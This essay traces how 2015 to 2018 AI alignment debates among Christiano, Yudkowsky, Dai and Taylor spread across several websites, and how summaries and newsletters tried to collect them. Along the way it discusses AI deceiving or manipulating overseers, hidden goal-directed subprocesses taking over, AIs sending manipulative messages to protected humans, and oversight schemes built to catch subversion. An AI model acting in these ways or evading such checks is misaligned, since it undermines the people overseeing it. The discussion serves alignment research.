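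Readers can still see at least some of the original comments. GreaterWrong's mirror shows one under *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, a page on why researchers should try to predict alignment problems before they appear. The commenter objects that nobody has clearly described a level of AI capability at which one of the predicted problems would become catastrophic. On LessWrong, the imported copy of Andreev and Bruylant's December 2016 proposal lists 27 comments. The import covered only public material, so it left out anything groups wrote in private subdomains.

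Adding to those discussions was awkward at first. Soon after the move, a reader who wanted to dispute one of Yudkowsky's alignment pages pressed the comment button. The article disappeared, and a notice invited the reader to ask questions and propose changes. A member of the LessWrong team agreed that the wording put too much emphasis on proposing changes, but thought comments should be less prominent on wiki pages anyway, because more of them would be out of date.

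## Arguments followed from site to site, 2015 to 2017

While Arbital was short of writers, Christiano was publishing long essays on what he then called "AI control" on his Medium blog. He needed no Likes there and could write on any topic. Dai commented on the essays repeatedly. Christiano also posted some of them on Arbital and defended his ideas in comments there and on the Agent Foundations Forum, so a critic might meet the same idea on several sites.

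In early 2018 Issa Rice, who wrote reference pages about AI safety, compiled a *List of discussions between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai* (2018) and, three weeks later, a *List of discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano* (2018). Three arguments from the preceding years were recorded in enough detail to follow closely. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued on Arbital about whether an AI could predict its instructions instead of asking for them. Jessica Taylor set out the dispute over messy AI in a post on the Agent Foundations Forum, and Dai and Christiano argued in the comments about human values and competition between AIs.

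| Date | Site | Move | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably late 2015 or 2016 | Arbital | Christiano proposes an AI that predicts most of its instructions | Yudkowsky replies on the same page, over several rounds |
| About 2016 | A separate comment thread | Christiano sets out his objections to MIRI's research strategy and asks for Yudkowsky's response | Another participant replies, having missed the comment at first |
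| Shortly before Taylor's post | Medium | Dai questions Christiano's proposals | Christiano says he has become more pessimistic and may have to think again |
| Winter of 2016–17 | Agent Foundations Forum | Taylor sets out both sides of the messy AI dispute | Several people reply there, and Soares says he is "weighing in late" |
| Same thread | Agent Foundations Forum | Dai says he is more pessimistic than either side | Taylor and Christiano reply there, over many rounds |

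### Yudkowsky and Christiano on predicting instructions

The Arbital exchange began with a difference over terms. Yudkowsky used Bostrom's word "genie" for an AI that carries out an order and then waits for the next one, and "sovereign" for an AI that decides for itself what is good in the long run. Christiano used "act-based" for the family of designs that includes his approval-directed agent, Arthur. An act-based agent does what its user would approve of, tell it to do, or want done in the short term. Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the name, but Yudkowsky was unsure whether to use it himself. Christiano had to explain that it covered more than approval direction.

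Yudkowsky thought a cautious genie might be much easier to build safely than a sovereign. People would give the genie short-term goals, check its plans and the effects it expected, and watch the results before asking for anything else. Christiano answered that the need for human input would cripple such a system, because every medium- or long-term decision would take up a person's time. If that person consulted other AIs before deciding, those AIs would need human input too, so the demand for human effort could grow exponentially.

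Christiano proposed replacing most of the questions with predictions. His method uses any genie that behaves safely under human supervision to build a "pseudo-genie" that consults a person only occasionally, at random. The rest of the time, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that prediction. If it consults someone one time in a hundred, a project that needed 5,000 human answers now needs about 50. Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie could fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would have failed too. He further claimed that if the person behaved sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong.

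Yudkowsky doubted that an AI's predictions would be good enough. He thought it might be far easier to get a cautious genie to make a burrito than to build an AI that knew what people would think of the long-term effects on society of AIs making burritos. The genie could follow a general rule to avoid unnecessary side effects and report large ones. Christiano did not see how anyone could specify such a rule unless the AI could predict what its user would count as harm.

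Christiano then asked whether Yudkowsky really expected a pseudo-genie to predict instructions that would get Christiano killed. Yudkowsky answered "Yes!" For more advanced systems, he was not convinced that a fatal outcome had to involve a wrong prediction. An AI that searches very widely for plans its overseer would accept may find a fatal one that he would accept by mistake, in which case it would kill him even though it had predicted his answer correctly. A useful design that could kill people only by mispredicting something would be a full solution to the alignment problem in principle, and Yudkowsky did not think Christiano had presented one. Christiano said he was claiming only that if a genie was already safe with human involvement, one could remove most of that involvement.

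Yudkowsky mostly accepted this version, as long as the predictions were accurate and not merely reasonable. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The guess is reasonable given the AI's evidence, but the person sees it as a ridiculous mistake. Earlier answers about human values may likewise fail to predict the next one, and Yudkowsky wanted a real person present for those cases.

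He also worried about small errors adding up. If a person would raise a vital objection about once in a hundred rounds of instructions, a system that always predicts the most likely response will never predict the objection, even though each prediction is reasonable on its own.

By the end Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano were probably "on mostly the same page" about the weaker claim. They differed mainly over how well the AIs that people ought to build could predict human behaviour. The exchange had at least identified where they disagreed, but it had taken several rounds of long comments on a single page, and Christiano described the point as roughly one step out of ten in his approach. They spent much of the exchange working out what the other was claiming, which they would have had to do on any site.

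They differed more over why they disagreed in general. Yudkowsky compared building a safe AI to building a space shuttle, which one badly chilled seal can destroy, and suspected that Christiano did not share his sense that small structural flaws add up to "automatic death". Christiano agreed that they differed about the chance of disaster but thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research.

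Elsewhere on Arbital, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed an AI ordered to paint all the cars pink. Christiano wanted the AI to learn from people's judgments that they would reject a plan with huge side effects. Yudkowsky thought researchers would have to solve some such problems themselves. Christiano suggested they could at least agree that it was an empirical question which problems would be hard to learn, but Yudkowsky worried that the answer might not come in time. Tests on simple systems might not settle the disagreement either. If a system misbehaved, Christiano could say that a more capable one would predict better, and if it did well, Yudkowsky could say that the test had left out the dangerous part. He was happy for people to try both approaches in parallel.

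In *Possibility of act-based agents*, Issa Rice reduces the scepticism about these designs to two doubts. The first, which is close to Yudkowsky's objection, is that an agent that maximises approval might trick its overseer into approving. The second is that the best way to predict the overseer might involve creating goal-directed processes inside the agent, which could eventually take over. Christiano himself had raised the possibility that goal-directed behaviour could reappear inside Arthur.

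### Taylor's account of the messy AI dispute

Taylor talked at length with Christiano, as well as with Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein, before she wrote her post. In the winter of 2016–17 she published a list of eighteen intuitions behind the two research programmes. She expected people to agree more easily on how compelling an intuition was than on which research to do. Both sides accepted four of the intuitions. Two were the premises about silly goals and deception that Yudkowsky and Christiano had long shared. The other two were that pushing almost any simple measure of success to its maximum produces something strange and bad, and that patching one such failure tends to lead to another.

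The case for MIRI's approach starts from what Taylor called cognitive reduction, which means clearing up a confusion by finding the mental process that would produce it. Her example of a successful reduction was minimax, a method for playing games such as chess. The program works out the opponent's most damaging reply to each possible move, then picks the move that leaves it best off. Someone could have discovered this method by paying attention to their own thinking during a game, so the programmer can explain a move by saying that an idealised person would have made it for the same reason.

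A neural network trained to predict mathematical facts may predict well, but it gives its makers no such explanation. The way it handles uncertainty is hidden in its learned parameters, so they understand logical uncertainty no better than before, which is why MIRI distrusted messy AI.

In Christiano's experience, technical problems usually either have a solution or are impossible for a reason that someone can state. Taylor gave an example from statistics. Theorists can often guarantee that a model will do well on data like its training data. They can't do this for clearly different data, because two models that agree on all the training data may behave completely differently on the new data. So Christiano wanted to look for a way to turn any AI technique into an equally powerful aligned one, and to look just as hard for a reason this could not work. A clear reason would help persuade AI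 developers that they had to coordinate.

He also thought that an AI could serve people's short-term wishes without researchers first solving decision theory. People don't have a settled decision theory, and they could work one out later if the AI left them able to keep thinking. Good reasoning might also be as messy as biology. Deep learning had succeeded by learning from data how to reason, while attempts to write down ideal rules had often done worse.

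He also thought the human time needed for supervision was manageable. A person might spend a whole day checking a decision that an AI made in a second, but would only need to check a few. Checking one decision in a million would add less than a tenth of a second of human time per decision. The person could also use other AIs to help check. Christiano had built this idea into ALBA, a proposal on his Medium blog and a forerunner of iterated amplification.

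Taylor found all the intuitions at least somewhat compelling. She was particularly interested in one that both sides largely shared, that simple rules of reasoning can work even where nobody can check the answers soon. Scientists, for instance, make predictions about distant galaxies they cannot visit. She thought the agreement on this represented "a great deal of progress". MIRI's kind of research might find such rules in a form too slow to run, and something like ALBA might then turn them into a practical system.

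One reader asked what the passage on this intuition meant. Taylor explained the danger with an example in which developers search for a short program that does well on many tasks when given a large amount of internet data. One such program simulates a universe at random, with a terminal somewhere in it, and lets the terminal's user decide the output. The user would probably be a civilisation with its own values, which could do well on the tasks until it had a chance to pursue its own ends. Taylor put the chance of getting an unaligned AI from this program at more than one in a billion. The reader now understood the danger but not how it related to the intuition. Taylor answered that the intuition was just a prediction that simple rules would probably generalise. She evidently rewrote the passage, because the sentence that had confused the reader is no longer in the post.

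Vanessa Kosoy had a more basic objection, which was that she did not think "messy" and "principled" was a meaningful distinction. She cared whether researchers could prove that an algorithm was aligned, or at least state a precise conjecture with a lot of evidence behind it. Taylor agreed that the original choice now looked false and that it was no longer obvious where the two sides really disagreed. She now guessed that they differed over whether to make aligned versions of the algorithms everyone else was using or to invent their own.

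Christiano did not accept Kosoy's standard either. He could imagine trusting an AI without a new mathematical theory if, for example, it was intelligent only because it imitated intelligent people. Kosoy replied that such a system would be no more than human, and that a learning algorithm might subtly distort the values it copied. Within one thread, the participants had replaced the question in Taylor's post with another and begun to disagree about what would count as an answer.

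A separate thread shows further signs of delay. In it, Christiano wrote a very long comment on the case for principled designs, accepting most of its premises. Issawiki's *MIRI vs Paul research agenda hypotheses* takes a similar argument from a post on MIRI's forum. The argument is that the first AIs able to change the world decisively will need to choose actions by their consequences, and that ordinary AI development will not deliberately build this ability into the top level of the system, so it will appear in some hidden part instead, with a more or less random goal. Christiano agreed that powerful systems would contain this kind of reasoning and that developers might not understand it, but he disagreed with MIRI over what researchers should do in response.

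MIRI worried that an AI that started with the wrong decision theory would keep it, because many decision theories give an agent no reason to switch to another. Christiano answered that an AI that deferred to people could use a wrong theory for a while and let them correct it. He wrote that nobody had offered a strong response. He also complained that Yudkowsky kept avoiding the case where deep learning was a central part of powerful AI, and said he would be most interested in Yudkowsky's reply. The participant who replied apologised, in effect, for having missed the comment earlier. Christiano thought the dispute was hard to settle because nobody could yet make a precise argument. If Yudkowsky or Soares gave one, he thought he could easily find the exact step he rejected.

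### Dai's disagreement with both sides

Dai explained in the comments under Taylor's post why he was more pessimistic than either Christiano or MIRI. He thought people might need a great deal of outside help and correction before they could work out what they really valued. Political and religious beliefs suggest that people's views diverge when they have no experiments or proofs to check them against. He also expected an aligned AI to have trouble competing with an unaligned one. In 2013 he had been "not entirely sure why" Christiano was more hopeful than he was, and after at least three years of argument he still did not understand why the others were so optimistic.

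Dai quoted a recent reply on the Medium blog in which Christiano had become more pessimistic and said he might have to "step back and think about the situation more broadly". Dai did not know how broadly Christiano had rethought things or what he had concluded. Christiano explained that he had been talking only about algorithms that model a person and then search for whatever the model rates highest, such as a translation program that looks for the translation a simulated reader would like best. Using two sites may not have caused the misunderstanding, since Dai had read the Medium reply and lacked a follow-up, which Christiano could have written on either site.

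Dai's understanding of MIRI's plan was also out of date. He described it in terms of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, and then do it. Taylor pointed out that Yudkowsky now preferred to start with an AI that performed limited tasks. Dai said he had noticed this and then forgotten it. He did not think Yudkowsky had ever written down why he changed his mind or how he would use such an AI.

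Yudkowsky gave some of his reasons on Arbital, where he told Christiano that a genie avoids many of the dangerous philosophical problems that a sovereign has to solve. Those comments probably came first, and if so, this is the best example in the three arguments of a point made on one site that did not reach another. The comments did not explain how Yudkowsky would use a genie. Dai guessed that the plan might be to gain time and work on CEV later, in which case Dai might disagree with MIRI much less. Soares confirmed in his late comment that this was roughly his own strategy: to build the least capable AI that could stabilise the world situation, then use the time to decide what to do with the future.

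### A hundred years in a secure place

To find out what Dai's worry about philosophy depended on, Taylor imagined an AI that puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, acquires as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and asks them after 100 years what to do next. They would not need to have worked out all their values by then, because they could leave some questions for another 100 years. Taylor admitted that the plan had many problems, including that everyone outside the box dies. She wanted to know which ones Dai thought were most serious, and whether building this AI would require solving philosophy.

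Dai thought 10,000 of the smartest, sanest and most philosophically able people might give a reasonable answer, depending on how well they could pass on their abilities to their descendants. But everyone left out would probably put their resources into rival AI projects. Other AIs would also have a strong reason to attack the box, perhaps by sending a manipulative message to the people inside. The defending AI would have to stop every attack, including those that use technologies nobody can foresee.

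Christiano was much less worried. He thought one person thinking for a day would do fine and that ten people thinking for ten days would do better, as long as they could make some progress. Keeping the box secure seemed no harder to him than protecting the AI's own hardware, and the AI could refuse to pass on messages. Dai replied that an AI, unlike a box full of people, can copy itself and compare the copies, spread across different kinds of hardware, or move through space at high acceleration. An attacker might also find a loophole in the definition of "secure" and get a message in without breaking any rule.

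Christiano granted that the difference added risk, but only until the AI could run the people as computer simulations and protect them in the same ways as itself. He also thought the example showed that the AI would not have to answer every philosophical question. It would have to understand what it means to keep people safe and give them control of resources, though that might be hard. Dai still wanted the people to be able to solve all the important problems eventually, and to leave their enormous power unused until they knew how to use it safely. He asked what fraction of humanity would vote to go back into the box for a second century. Christiano pictured the box growing into a small city and then a small country, and thought many people would be happy with that.

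Christiano and Dai had this exchange in one thread, where each could see everything the other had written about the box. Christiano still said more than once that they were going around in circles, and suggested that he might have failed to communicate his view or might be missing part of Dai's. Dai worried about getting bogged down in a scenario nobody had meant to be realistic and suggested returning to Christiano's actual proposals. Christiano agreed to drop the example, which he had hoped would be easier to agree about but no longer thought was.

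### Merging by coin flip

Dai's remaining objection to the box concerned alliances. He expected AIs to merge into larger systems with combined goals, because they could then avoid duplicating work and overpower the rest. An AI that had to wait for people to decide whether a merger was acceptable might get left out or accept a bad one.

Christiano thought a simple rule would probably capture most of the benefit. Two AIs, A and B, with equal influence can jointly build a powerful agent that secures control over the future, then flip a coin to decide which gets to use it. They could still strike a bargain before the flip. Dai answered that the rule is unfair if the two value resources differently. In his example, A's utility is linear in resources, so twice as much is twice as good, while B's is logarithmic, so each doubling adds the same amount.

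Suppose A and B flip a coin to divide 100 units, with 99 going to the winner and 1 to the loser. A expects 50 units on average and is no worse off than with an equal split. For B, an equal split is worth ln 50, or about 3.9, while the flip is worth the average of ln 1 and ln 99, about 2.3, the same as a guaranteed 10 units. If the loser got nothing, B's expected utility would be minus infinity, and B would refuse the flip unless B was certain to win.

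Dai argued that what happens when talks fail affects each side's bargaining power. If the fallback is the coin flip, A can offer B 20 units and keep 80. B prefers this to the flip, and A gets 30 units more than its average from the flip. If the fallback were an equal split, B would have no reason to accept less than 50.

Christiano answered that the fallback was already something like a coin flip. An AI that doesn't mind risk can keep making large bets until it has lost everything or gained enough to win a war. If laws could stop that, they could also stop AIs from forming dominant alliances. Dai then described a case where the fallback is safe for B. A, B and a third AI, C, each hold a third of the universe in a stalemate. A and B can destroy C if they join forces, and C has nobody to join. With the same 100 units, B is certain to hold about 33 if talks fail, so it would be foolish to trade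 them for a coin flip worth only 10.

Christiano was not sure this was worth pursuing, because the examples did little to raise his estimate of how much value would be lost. He thought the main difference between them was that he was looking for problems serious enough to be worth working on, while Dai wanted an argument that there would be no serious problems. If Christiano was right, no answer about a single bargain could have satisfied them both.

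### How much solving alignment would be worth

The same thread led to a more specific disagreement about Christiano's claim, made on his Medium blog, that the prospect of other, later dangers should not change the value of alignment research by more than about a factor of two. Dai had not understood the claim on the blog and asked him which two numbers he was comparing.

Christiano replied with a rough model in which P₁ is the probability that the world learns to coordinate effectively before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic if unaligned, and P₂ is the probability that it does so before the next great danger. If there is no later danger, solving alignment raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 − P₁. If there is one, solving alignment helps only when the world learns to coordinate between the two, so the gain is P₂ − P₁. Christiano claimed that P₂ − P₁ is at least half of 1 −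 P₁. For example, if P₁ is 20% and P₂ is 60%, the later danger reduces the gain from 80 percentage points to 40.

Dai thought Christiano was far too confident about this. If P₂ is only 30%, the gain falls to 10 points, an eighth of the original figure. Dai added that philosophical mistakes differ from destructive technologies, because almost any AI would want to prevent widespread destruction, but unaligned AIs could exploit the time that aligned ones spent waiting for people to think. Another participant objected that an unaligned AI might also have complicated values that took a long time to work out. Dai and Christiano still disagreed, but a direct request for a number, soon after Christiano complained about going around in circles, had given them a specific figure to debate.

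### Whether an aligned AI could compete

Dai expected alignment to take a lot of extra work because it makes an AI more complicated. A system with a human controller at its core, or a long process for working out human values, has more to design, maintain and protect than one that maximises paperclips. Christiano hoped to find a way to convert any AI into an aligned one with a fixed amount of extra work, however much effort had gone into the original. Dai asked him to state this formally and said that if he had understood the idea correctly, no such conversion could exist.

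Christiano conceded that a fixed amount was too strong. He wanted a recipe for aligning each line of AI research that required work growing more slowly than the research itself. If alignment took 10 years of work for a project of 100 years, it might take 100 for a project of 10,000, and its share of the total would fall from 10% to 1%. Dai objected that even if two lines of research each had a recipe, a combination of them might not. Christiano planned to solve each separately and then the combination, starting with those that developers were most likely to use. He admitted that this had little chance of succeeding without new ideas.

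They also disagreed about what researchers would learn if they failed. Dai thought an efficient aligned AI almost certainly could exist, so researchers were unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody could build one and would learn only that it took more time and money. Taylor expected that in this case they would know within ten years, after making aligned versions of many algorithms and finding each time that some source of power was missing. Christiano eventually suggested that he and Dai leave part of the disagreement until his research was further along, and he may have been right that more arguing would not help yet.

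### Criticism that nobody wrote down

Dai found it strange that so few people had commented on Christiano's ideas online. He told Christiano he had asked to be invited to any future MIRI workshops on those ideas, in case most of the discussion was happening offline.

Dai returned to this on the EA Forum in 2017. The head of technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a research funder, had published his doubts about MIRI's approach there and given about a 75% chance that other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, was more promising. Dai worried that Christiano's work looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's, and noted that people at MIRI had apparently examined it without writing down their criticisms. The summary of a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with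 Paul Christiano*, still describes many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI as "messy" and not yet precise.

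## What an outsider had to do to follow the debate, 2015 to 2018

Even Dai, after years of arguing with Christiano, sometimes learned only by chance that Christiano had changed his mind. In 2017 Dai reread Christiano's March 2016 essay and noticed notes that Christiano had added since. In one, Christiano wrote that the problem the essay treated as most serious had stopped seeming so by the end of 2016. Dai took this to mean that other parts of the plan now looked harder, not that this one had become easier. He pointed this out to Daniel Dewey, the head of technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, who had favoured Christiano's approach over MIRI's. Anyone who read the essay when it came out and didn't reopen it could easily have kept arguing with the older view.

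### Where to look, and what the words meant

By the summer of 2018, the reading on Christiano's research alone was spread over several sites. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), a long LessWrong post, begins by recommending an introduction by Ajeya Cotra, then responses by Yudkowsky and Taylor, various LessWrong discussions, and Christiano's blog, including Dai's comments there.

It was hard for an outsider to be sure she had found every reply. For example, Yudkowsky objected on Arbital that an AI might find a fatal plan its overseer would accept by mistake, and Christiano's immediate answer was on the same page. If he thought of a better one six months later, it could be in an essay on Medium, in a comment under someone else's essay, or on the Agent Foundations Forum, so she had to check all of them. If she found nothing, she still couldn't conclude that he had no better answer,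 because he might have given it to Yudkowsky in person.

An outsider also had to learn the vocabulary, some of which changed. One of Christiano's central ideas was HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In it, Hugh, the overseer, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. In effect, he is asking a copy of himself, who can ask another copy, and so on. In the weak version, the copies can only pass questions down and answers back up. In the strong version, they can also talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory. According to Zhu, most people thought "HCH" meant the weak version, but by the time Zhu was writing, Christiano always meant the strong one.

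This could lead a critic to object to the wrong version of the proposal. If Hugh doesn't know calculus, it is hard to see how copies of him that only exchange questions and answers could design a rocket, but copies that share a memory might gradually work out the mathematics. Zhu thought this was possible, though he was still somewhat confused about the details.

Estimates of the overall danger were no easier to compare. In one comment, Dai compared three of them and could not tell who was really more optimistic. One writer gave about a 90% chance of successful alignment on his own judgment, or 80% after allowing for other people's views. Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence in the next century at 1% to 10%. Christiano had guessed that alignment problems would destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value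 if AI became solidly superhuman fairly soon. Wiblin's figure was the lowest, even though his "serious catastrophe" seemed to cover more than the alignment failures the other two had in mind.

### Rice's two lists

In early 2018, Issa Rice posted lists on the Cause Prioritization Wiki that made the arguments easier to find. He had started the wiki as a college freshman. He recalls in *Portfolio of Issa Rice* that he wanted people to compare causes in public because the organisations doing this work published little of it. He had trouble finding contributors willing to put in much effort.

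Rice arranged the exchanges between Yudkowsky and Christiano by date, so a reader could see which came first. Rice also collected exchanges between Christiano and Dai, which range well beyond alignment into ethics, decision theory and anthropics (how to reason from the fact that one exists). A reader interested only in Christiano's current proposals would still have had to work out which exchanges mattered.

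A list of public discussions leaves out private talk, a large omission for this group, and criticisms that people thought of but never wrote down. Listing discussions by pairs of people also misses that one person sometimes explained another's position. For example, Taylor told Dai that Yudkowsky now preferred to start with an AI for limited tasks, in a thread where Yudkowsky was not arguing.

Another compilation, Timelines Wiki's timeline of Dai's publications, shows how easily comments could be missed. It counts comments as of 15 February 2018, and its summary lists seven venues, most of them mailing lists. The summary omits Christiano's Medium blog and the Agent Foundations Forum, although Dai made many of his objections to Christiano on those two sites, in comments under other people's posts. For the mailing lists, the timeline mainly includes threads that Dai started, and its compiler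 expected to have missed some substantive replies.

Rice's browser tabs give a rough idea of how many sites a persistent reader used. Issawiki's *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a page of notes he kept later, ends with eleven links he had saved while closing tabs. Five lead to LessWrong or its mirrors, two to MIRI's website, and one each to Arbital, the EA Forum, Robin Hanson's blog and Rice's own list of discussions between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

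The lists are some evidence that the debate was hard to follow, since they would have been less useful if the arguments were all in one place. But Rice liked compiling lists and might have made these anyway. In *Effective altruism links* he had already complained that discussions of effective altruism were happening "in disparate places", and had begun collecting those too. Other people also found the alignment lists useful, which is better evidence. The EA Forum's wiki later included both as further reading on Christiano.

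### When finding the arguments was not enough

There was already a lot to read before 2015. *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, a proposal written when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, describes what people had to do to understand the risk from AI clearly. They had to read several books, hundreds of articles and blog posts, and the archives of several forums and of the private decision theory list. They then had to fill in the missing steps in the reasoning and spend dozens of hours talking with experts such as Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman. So a newcomer would have had a lot to do even if everyone had stayed on LessWrong after 2015.

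Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) is the most detailed account of how hard it was to understand MIRI's position. He says his views came from five years of conversations with MIRI's researchers and from a large amount of writing spread over LessWrong, the Agent Foundations Forum, Arbital and MIRI's own website. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for MIRI's research on principled designs, but the results were not very persuasive to them and did not seem to capture what MIRI thought.

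Dewey fell back on the simpler argument that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that at some point people will no longer be able to intervene. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason, he argued, its designers will make many mistakes, and even a minor one may be catastrophic. He therefore thought MIRI's research was attractive mainly because it might protect against problems nobody had foreseen.

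Soares called this a decent summary but corrected the emphasis. He said that MIRI often concentrated on kinds of failure it thought were easy to foresee, and that he would have given less weight to unknown ones. Dewey had believed that thinking about particular failures was the wrong way to understand MIRI's work, so he asked for examples. Soares's own example, logical uncertainty, had confused Dewey because MIRI did not seem to have chosen that problem with any particular failure in mind. According to a further reply, MIRI expected work on each basic problem to help with many known failures, so there was usually no simple match between a problem and a failure.

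Dewey had been asking MIRI's researchers directly and was still wrong about a basic part of their reasoning, so having to follow four websites can't explain much of his misunderstanding, though it may have slowed him down. Soares also mentioned that MIRI and Open Philanthropy were discussing the subject privately and hoped to publish some of that discussion later, so readers of the public exchange again saw only part of the argument.

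Academics did better with individual papers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five MIRI papers. Dewey found that they generally described the papers' questions, conclusions and relevance to AI risk thoughtfully and accurately, and that some thought certain papers novel and impressive. But most were unconvinced that the research would do much to reduce the risk. He accepted that MIRI's unusual writing style and its position outside universities put some researchers off, but doubted that this explained most of their lack of interest. The reviews suggest that outsiders could follow the technical work when they had complete papers and didn't have to piece together a dispute from comment threads.

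Separate sites made it harder to know who was involved. In the discussion of Dewey's post, Dai worried that Open Philanthropy's advisers on its grant to MIRI all leaned towards machine learning. Someone replied that they couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, one of those advisers. Dai looked at the Agent Foundations Forum and named eight other people, including Kosoy and Slepnev. Several of the eight had not been MIRI employees at the time of the grant.

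Rice thought the hardest disagreements to study came down to intuition. He complained in Issawiki's list that the two sides kept using the same few examples, such as the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and that he had little idea how to make progress without access to "eliezer/paul's brain". He also credited the researcher David Manheim with suggesting that some disagreements might only be confusions over definitions. Better links would not have helped with either problem. Yudkowsky and others published a series of conversations on LessWrong in late 2021, and Rice was again writing summaries. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* describes one conversation as jumping "between a lot of different topics", even though the whole series was on one site.

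### Digests, an FAQ and a newsletter

MIRI's own researchers were the first to gather the material for newcomers. Their three digests of 2015 linked to recent work on the Agent Foundations Forum and elsewhere, according to an update in *New forum for MIRI research*. Taylor covered reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult those same devices. Fallenstein covered corrigibility and related ideas, including how to make an AI indifferent to certain changes to its goals. LaVictoire covered Dai's decision theory and the logic of provability, which deals with what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. They were mostly summarising their own circle's work, so they were unlikely to misunderstand it. But the digests left out the dispute over messy AI, which Taylor was the first to set out at comparable length on the forum, in the winter of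 2016–17.

Zhu wrote his July 2018 FAQ on Christiano's research after being very confused about it himself and finding that others shared his confusions. He checked with Christiano many times, and Christiano asked him to correct what Zhu called "serious errors" in earlier drafts. Since Zhu got important things wrong even with that much access, readers who had only the essays probably did too.

Readers often missed the parts of iterated amplification meant to keep the assistants aligned. They thought it only involved running an assistant for longer, training a new assistant to imitate the result, and repeating. In Christiano's plan, the stronger team also picks some of the new assistant's decisions at random, thoroughly examines the reasoning behind them, and severely punishes any sign of subversion. The assistant might get away with deception most of the time, but the penalty is supposed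 to make trying too risky. Zhu also found that people took Christiano's optimism to mean that he thought he had a solution, when he considered the research far from complete.

Yudkowsky commented under the FAQ that he didn't want to spend much time arguing with it until he knew how far Christiano agreed with it, but he gave his best guess at where he and Christiano differed. One difference was over corrigibility. Christiano thought it had a simple core that an AI could learn, and he expected a somewhat corrigible AI to want to become more corrigible. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could learn corrigibility from examples labelled by people, because he thought deference was an unnatural way for a mind to work. Zhu later added a note that Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views.

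Even with the FAQ in front of them, Yudkowsky and Christiano misunderstood each other. Christiano said that part of Yudkowsky's criticism seemed to respond to a misreading of his proposal. On the same page, a reader who had been following the exchange thought that most of the progress came from Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations one at a time, which was bound to be slow because there are far more wrong interpretations than right ones. The reader asked why the two didn't spend a weekend together and sort it out. Another replied that a private meeting might be more efficient but would keep everyone else from seeing how they had reached their conclusions.

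The FAQ did help some outsiders. One wrote that it was the first time they had felt they understood Christiano's research as a whole rather than just pieces of it, and that it had played a large part in their decision to work on it. Another reader still could not see how HCH differed from a step of iterated amplification, and a third noted that Zhu called Christiano only "Paul" until the acknowledgements at the end. More explanations of the same ideas appeared in 2019 and 2020, after the Alignment Forum had published introductory series on them.

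Someone at a seminar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley suggested taking turns to collect new papers. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student there, volunteered to do it all because he was already summarising papers for himself. After trying out a newsletter of these summaries on colleagues for almost two months, he began sending it publicly in April 2018. It came out weekly, with a spreadsheet of all the summaries (Shah 2018, *Alignment Newsletter*). He also gave his own opinion of each work, partly because authors tend to be too positive about their own ideas.

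After a year, the Alignment Newsletter had 889 subscribers, Shah (2019) reported in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*. He estimated that only 100 to 200 of them could be technical or policy researchers in AI safety. To find out who the rest were, he looked up 25 subscribers at random, but he usually couldn't tell why the ones he didn't already know had signed up. One reader said that without the newsletter they wouldn't know how to find all the new papers and posts. A second-year college student was slowly learning the field by looking up whatever they didn't understand in the summaries. By September 2019 the newsletter had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

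Few errors came to light through the newsletter, perhaps because hardly anyone told Shah about them. Apart from one colleague's feedback, he received a comment on its content only about once every three or four weeks. One reader said they seldom commented because most subscribers read the newsletter by email and would never see the comment. Shah also worried a little that nearly everyone in the field, reading the same summaries, might pick up the same mistaken belief from him and then become more confident in it because everyone else believed it.

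Each issue took Shah about 15 hours, but he often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. His spreadsheet contained nothing from before 2018, so a newcomer could not use it to catch up on what Christiano, Dai and Yudkowsky had argued about in the previous three years.

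## The case for a single place of discussion, 2016 to 2017

Lists, FAQs and newsletters helped people find arguments that had already scattered. Anna Salamon wanted to bring the arguments back to one site. She ran the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on reasoning. She made her case in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, posted on LessWrong on 27 November 2016. It drew 365 comments, according to GreaterWrong (2016).

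### From AI safety to shared reading

Salamon believed the world needed "something like a miracle of good thought" to have decent odds of survival. She thought the small community around LessWrong and effective altruism had a real chance of helping, since it had already done much to make concern about AI risk respectable. To help, it would have to work on both technical AI safety and the wider situation in which AI would arrive. She thought this probably required people to think together and build on each other's ideas over time.

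For thinking to accumulate, people have to reply to one another, share terms, and build on arguments they have accepted as probably valid. When someone points out an error, others have to take the criticism into account or answer it. Salamon called this a single conversation, as opposed to many people thinking separately and occasionally inspiring each other.

She thought such a conversation works much better when everyone can assume that the others have read the same posts. LessWrong had once provided this shared reading with the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. By 2016, she wrote, you could no longer count on five people at a gathering having read any particular post. There was also no site where a popular post would reliably get answers and where readers would object if somebody later ignored its evidence. She hoped LessWrong could become that site again, though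 she also mentioned Arbital and the EA Forum as candidates.

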